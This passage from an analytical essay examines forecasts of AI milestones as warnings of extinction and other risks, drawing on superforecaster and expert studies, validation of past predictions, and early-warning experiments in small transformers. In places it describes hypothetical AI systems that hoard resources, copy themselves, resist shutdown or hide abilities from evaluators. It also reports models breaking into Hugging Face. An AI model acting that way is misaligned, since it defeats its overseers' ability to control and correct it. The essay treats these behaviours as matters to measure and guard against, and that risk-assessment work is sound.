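| A machine passes the Kurzweil and Kapor Turing test (2030) | 0.27% | 1.1 | 0.15% | 0.8 |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence (2040) | 0.14% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 1.4 |
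| AI makes purchases for companies on its own (2030) | 0.02% | 1.0 | 0.98% | 1.6 |

The Turing test question, about the $20,000 bet, did badly with both groups. The superforecasters thought a pass by 2030 was plausible, giving it a 43% chance, but that it would provide little evidence about extinction risk. The experts would on average lower their estimate of the risk after a pass, but only five of them rated the question, and the drop could easily be noise.

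The superforecasters' numbers for the Turing test closely resemble those for Event A, which scored only 0.06%. Their actual average score is higher because the researchers scored each person before averaging. If one forecaster would raise their estimate and another would lower it, the average estimate may hardly move even though both have learnt something.

The superforecasters' highest scores mostly went to visible harm or to conditions that would make harm easy. They came closest to agreeing on the pathogen question, which doesn't involve an AI system. It depends on whether, in a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists, at least 60% consider such a pathogen possible within 70 years and at least 30% think somebody could produce one for under $5 million.

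The event with the highest score would be a very poor tripwire, because it provides no information until a million people have died. The formula does not account for lead time or for whether anyone could still act on the answer.

The shutdown of a power-seeking AI is a better candidate. In this question, developers have to disable a system that cost more than $5 million after it does something like hoarding resources, copying itself or hacking. The question scored in the top half with both groups. Its rank was also the most stable among the superforecasters' later questions when McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ratings. Such a shutdown might come before any serious harm, but the question's 2050 deadline is far too late for a developer deciding on safeguards today.

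### Are popular questions poor ones?

To see whether the interviews had been worth the effort, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly by number of participants. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = .025). For later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

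People on forecasting sites often choose questions because they are fun or important in themselves, so it isn't surprising that few of their questions are informative about extinction. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because most of the questions from the interviews had already passed a filter based partly on quick ratings by the same eight superforecasters, while the questions from the sites were chosen only for popularity. Some of the ninefold advantage may therefore come from the filter and not from the interviews. A fairer test would filter a few hundred questions from the sites in the same way and compare those that pass with the questions from the interviews.

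About a third of the interview questions were about concrete harm from AI, compared with a tenth of the questions on the sites. People who use the sites to look for early signs of danger may therefore be following questions mostly about AI progress, investment and politics.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Single respondents produced some of the most striking numbers. One superforecaster gave AI restricting people's rights only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened, from 0.1% to 10%. This gives a score of 25%. For the group to average 3.55%, the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%, and their scores alone would put the question below the one on pathogens. The multiplier of 13.4 also comes from this respondent, since the other seven would on average not have changed their estimates.

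McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because one unusual opinion among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. Keeping them is reasonable for finding questions that deserve more study, but not for ranking them. Without that one rating, the questions from the interviews are still roughly six times as informative as the popular ones for 2030, so the main comparison depends less on this person than the ranking does.

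After a correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions had significantly different scores in either group. The study therefore can't establish that restricted rights would be more informative than a Turing test pass, even though their average scores differ by a factor of 13. There is better evidence for the broader claim that questions written to be informative score higher than questions chosen for popularity. The experts' scores are even less certain, because only four to six experts rated each question.

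The ratings also date from 2023. When seven of the superforecasters were surveyed again in early 2024, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, which raised the group's average to 0.94%. If estimates of the risk can change that much in under a year, judgements about what would change them may have shifted too. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they update as they said they would.

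Extinction was also the only outcome the researchers scored. Passing a Turing test could be good evidence that a model can run romance frauds and still score close to zero, because fraud doesn't threaten the species. Even a model that made a pandemic with ten million deaths much more likely might barely change a forecast of whether the population will fall below 5,000. The same formula would work for the other disasters that company thresholds cover, but for most of them nobody has asked forecasters the equivalent question.

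### Same event, different lesson

Human-machine parity scored 0.14% with the superforecasters and 4.19% with the experts. The two groups gave parity similar chances of happening by 2040 (53% and 60%, respectively) but disagreed about what it would mean.

Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 17%, gives machines a 60% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, and would raise the risk estimate 1.4-fold if they did. The estimate would rise to about 24% if machines reached parity and fall to about 7% if they didn't, so this expert would learn more from machines still being behind in 2040. A typical superforecaster in this group would learn almost nothing either way, because they doubt that matching human intelligence leads to extinction. A capability milestone is mostly informative to people who already believe that the capability is dangerous. Sceptics want to see the harm, or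 at least the behaviour that would cause it.

The two groups can also read the same words differently. The most informative event on the experts' list was the absence of any aligned general AI by 2070. "Aligned" means that the system does well on tests of whether it acts as people intend, and that experts believe it acts that way. If no such system existed by then, the experts would on average become more worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built general AI of any kind.

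Questions about later dates also scored higher among the experts. Those for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9%, against 0.63% for 2030 (p = .043), and the difference remained when the researchers removed any one question or respondent. This is discouraging for anyone hoping for a decisive early warning, because the events that experts worried about AI consider most informative are decades away.

### Looking for a milestone both camps would accept

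*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two camps closer together. The project ran in April and May 2023, before the ratings for the conditional trees, and included all eight superforecasters from the conditional-tree study. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about what sceptics think.

The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant put in 31. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The outcome in dispute was either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

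The arguments changed few minds. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI that spring rather than the debate. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

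Participants rated 33 short-term questions in about ten minutes each and a few in more depth. The researchers then formed all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, and calculated how much each answer could be expected to narrow the gap between them. One question stood out. It was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things:

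- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help;
- acquire resources effectively;
- avoid being shut down when operating outside a test.

In one of its two versions, this was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, on whether AI would create and deploy new AI software by itself, was best for seven.

Even the best question would do little to reduce disagreement. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the worried participant put it at 22.9%. If an evaluator reported these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would stay at about 0.2% and the worried participant's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap. If no such report came by 2030, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Their combined judgement is that the second result is more likely, so on average the gap of almost 23 points would shrink by about one point, or 5%.

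The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if the finding occurred, but gave the finding only a 1% chance of occurring. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from years passing without the finding.

The absence of a report is reassuring only if a competent evaluator has had enough access to look for these abilities and the model hasn't hidden them. Worried participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that danger was closer than they had expected, while others would be relieved that evaluators were good enough to catch it in time.

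Several familiar indicators scored zero with the median person in both camps, including US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year until 2030, AI independently writing review articles and popular apps, and a law requiring tests before deployment. Wording may explain some of the zeros. Both camps considered it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals, but a question about at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this also scored zero. One participant thought such a demonstration would be too easy to produce, and another said the result would depend entirely on who judged it.

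Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question of whether superforecasters would become much more worried scored 1.15% with the sceptics. The question of whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates scored 2.43% with the worried group and zero with the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. That makes sense, but a tester can't use these questions to decide what to look for.

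The worried group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Capability tests in the next few years are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

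Even when the researchers picked the best question for each participant, the median score was 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Several events together can be more informative. In their follow-up survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked the seven superforecasters about every combination of four events: restricted rights, feasible pathogens, a million deaths with an ineffective response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

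## How earlier milestones fared when they were reached

Forecasters who say how much an event would change their view of a risk are also making a prediction about themselves. Once AI reaches the milestone, other people can check that prediction. Validating a milestone means checking three things:

- AI reached it about when forecasters expected.
- It came before the danger it was meant to announce, with enough lead time for somebody to act.
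- People changed their estimates of that danger by about as much as they had said they would.

Most published checks of earlier milestones cover only whether the predicted dates were right. Dates are the easiest to score but matter least for a tripwire, which triggers whenever a model reaches it, whether in 2025 or 2035. Still, a developer who expected 2035 may have no safeguards ready in 2025.

### How good the dates were

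One of the largest forecasting errors was in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when models would reach various capabilities. Most expected that models would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached another of the capabilities, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

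Early checks of this kind can only show that a forecast date was too late. If forecasters expect a milestone in 2035, its arrival in 2025 would show that their date was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2035 has passed. The virology forecast was still badly wrong, but two early arrivals don't show that the other dates were too late as well.

Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this problem. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

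| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse. A single surprise, faster improvement in language models, could explain all four errors, so they don't count as independent mistakes. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

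Forecasts made only a year ahead have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid AI progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On one programming benchmark they expected 88%, but the actual result was 80.9%. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles, where they expected 62% and the best result was 82%. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

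In 2024, forecasters made a more ambitious prediction, giving a chance of over 50% that an AI system would solve all of Google DeepMind's own hacking challenges by the end of 2025 (Listwan, 2024, *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*). The models Google DeepMind had tested could manage only simple tasks. The later Cybench scores make the forecast look reasonable, but only a result on the full set of challenges could settle it, because one unsolved challenge would make it wrong.

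In 2026, an AI model nearly reached the level forecast for the end of the year while the forecasting survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers a panel gave between 20 April and 11 May. One question was how long a software task a model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best model could then manage 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the surprise came from a delay in measurement, since AISI had already been testing the model in April.

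In biology, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test but overestimated how much models would help beginners in the Active Site laboratory trial. Forecasters who correctly predict when models will reach each benchmark can therefore still misjudge how dangerous those models will be.

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so a good record on dates does not show whose risk estimates to trust.

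### Whether the danger came later

Researchers need dates for both the milestone and the danger to check lead time, and they usually have only one. The virology study concerned the risk of an epidemic in 2028, so they can't make the comparison yet. Even what happens in 2028 will be very weak evidence, because such an epidemic is unlikely in any single year even if the milestone has raised the risk.

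In at least one case, an attack followed a hacking milestone. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about 15 months after models began to solve expert hacking puzzles. A single incident can't show how long the interval usually is, or how often models score highly and no attack follows.

Cybercrime figures will soon allow a broader check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts predicted the losses that victims would report to the FBI if AI progress up to 2030 were slow and if it were rapid. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid but losses stay near the lower path, that would count against using general progress as a warning of cybercrime. Losses near the higher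 path would be harder to interpret, because losses had already doubled between 2022 and 2025 and could keep rising for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Whether people updated as they had said

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI reached the virology milestone, matching the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by early 2026. Anyone who held both views would have to give that result a chance of 20% or less, since a higher chance would put the overall risk above 0.3%.

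AI matched the top team, so people who think like these experts should have raised their estimates about fivefold. The closest thing to a check is the survey by Parry and colleagues, which began no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result. Before learning the laboratory trial's result, its 77 respondents gave a median risk for 2028 of 0.3%, the same as the earlier estimate.

This is weak evidence that the promised update didn't happen. The surveys had different respondents, and opinions varied so widely that two samples could easily have different medians. In the later survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. The result is more surprising because the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made its estimates slightly higher.

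New safeguards might explain part of it. The experts in the earlier study estimated that the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. AI companies strengthened their protections in 2025, but I doubt that this alone would cancel a fivefold increase. Some respondents may not have known that AI had passed the test.

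Parry and colleagues also asked the same people twice, which allows a better comparison. Three months later, of the 65 who knew the trial's results, 26 had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it unchanged and 9 had raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which was the right direction because models had helped beginners less than most of them expected. Their estimates also converged, but they had seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial's results may not fully explain the convergence. The published summary compares group medians, which can't show whether each person moved as far as they had said they would.

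The 2026 expert panel has also rated twice, nine months apart, how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. But the comparison doesn't link the rise to any milestone, or to a change that people had said they would make.

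A long series of upward revisions, unlike a single one, would be a sign of bad forecasting, because someone who expects to be more impressed next year should raise their estimate now.

### Learning or moving the goalposts

People often disagree about whether passing a milestone has changed anything. Forecasting became an example in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, from October 2025, reported that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1 to 2 years. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark.

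A separate contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by about 20 points.

People disagree about what these scores mean. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the headlines about AI overtaking them in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It thinks the best approach is for people and AI to work together. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and asks whether it can also make *conditional* forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

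Demanding a harder test just because a model passed the old one is moving the goalposts. A new test is justified when the critic can name a specific fact that the old one missed. The case is stronger if they raised the objection before the result, or if the model could either pass or fail the new test. For example, the superforecasters' latest predictions on ForecastBench dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment. The institute pointed this out itself and planned a new round with human forecasters. Asking to see that round before accepting the result is reasonable.

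The virology test is harder to judge. People who now give it less weight can cite new evidence from the laboratory trial, where beginners with models did no better on the core tasks than those without. Sceptics had predicted a similar result. But anyone who once said that a pass would raise their estimate fivefold has no good reason to discount it now for being only a written test, because they knew that then. The trial's results can't explain the 0.3% in Parry and colleagues' first survey, because respondents hadn't yet seen them.

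### Early warnings in small transformers

Developers would like to know when a model is about to gain an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to provide such warnings for small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The results matter here mainly because Howe held the warnings to a much higher standard than anyone has applied to a danger milestone.

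Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence the way it went before. A model that has processed "Mrs Okafor" once will then predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". A simpler component that looks back at the previous word usually forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points and treated the appearance of this component as the warning that induction would follow.

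The warning came a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. It also predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the ability sooner (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. The correlation alone would not have revealed this.

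Howe used 15 of the models to set a window about 300 steps wide in which the ability should appear. Howe designed the window to be right 90% of the time, and it was right for all of the other 15 models. Howe then committed to the rule in writing before testing it on new models. It was right for all 10 wider models and for 9 of the 10 models that learned a different artificial language.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could never learn induction. Ten saw text without any repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few. None triggered the warning. Howe then tried to break the rule by inventing a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason. The component that looks at the previous word now formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for each. A stricter rule, which also required early signs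 of induction itself, gave no false alarms.

Biology exams may have the same weakness as the original rule, because training a model to tutor students would also raise its score.

Changes to the training method also broke the fixed window. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the lead became more than twice as long. A proportional rule worked better:

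step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the warning.

If the warning comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950. Howe allowed a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step, and the ability appeared within that range in all five models trained at a new learning rate.

The right version of the rule for each language gave no false alarms in 33 models that couldn't learn the ability, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Howe also reports that in earlier experiments on a different kind of learning, one signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe retested it, it gave false alarms and turned out to have mostly detected the changes Howe had made to the training.

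These experiments do not show that the method works on frontier systems, as Howe acknowledges. They cover one ability in very small models, and researchers already knew that ability's precursor. Nobody knows which internal component comes before the ability to plan an attack. A company also can't train 30 copies of its largest model to see how much the timing varies, and it has no comparison set of large models guaranteed never to gain the ability.

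### A procedure for new milestones

Howe's standards can still be applied to milestones for large models. A repeat of the laboratory trial is a good example because Parry and colleagues have already collected some of the forecasts.

1. *Register the criteria.* Before testing starts, an independent body should publish the tasks, the models, the effort testers will put into elicitation, the result that counts and the deadline. It should also settle what happens if somebody changes the rules. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion in 2025. OpenAI removed the category in April, so the question had no answer. Exact wording matters as well. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the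 US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this didn't count, because the models were already out.

2. *Include cases where no warning should sound.* A repeat trial could add a group that uses a weak older model, and perhaps another whose model does well in biology exams but badly at troubleshooting. Cheap benchmarks allow many more such cases, including small models trained without the relevant data. Testers need about 30 of them without a false alarm before they can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 10%.

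3. *Record the expected update.* Each forecaster should state their current estimate of a specific harm, their estimate if AI reaches the milestone, their estimate if it doesn't, and the chance that it will. They should also name any other news that would justify a different answer. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of beginners with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat. If 25% succeeded, against 5% with the internet alone, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. AI forecasters could produce such numbers cheaply, but nobody yet knows how good they are at conditional questions.

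4. *Check it afterwards.* The same people should answer the same question shortly before and shortly after the result comes out, so that other news has little time to interfere. One way to score each of them is

share of the promised update = ln(new estimate ÷ old estimate) ÷ ln(promised estimate ÷ old estimate).

Someone who promised to go from 0.3% to 0.7% but stopped at 0.4% has made about a third of the promised update. The organisers should score the date separately and keep recording the harm for years afterwards, since lead time can't be measured until the harm occurs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Whoever runs this check should be independent too, because a developer whose model has just reached a milestone has an obvious interest in finding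 that the milestone never meant much.
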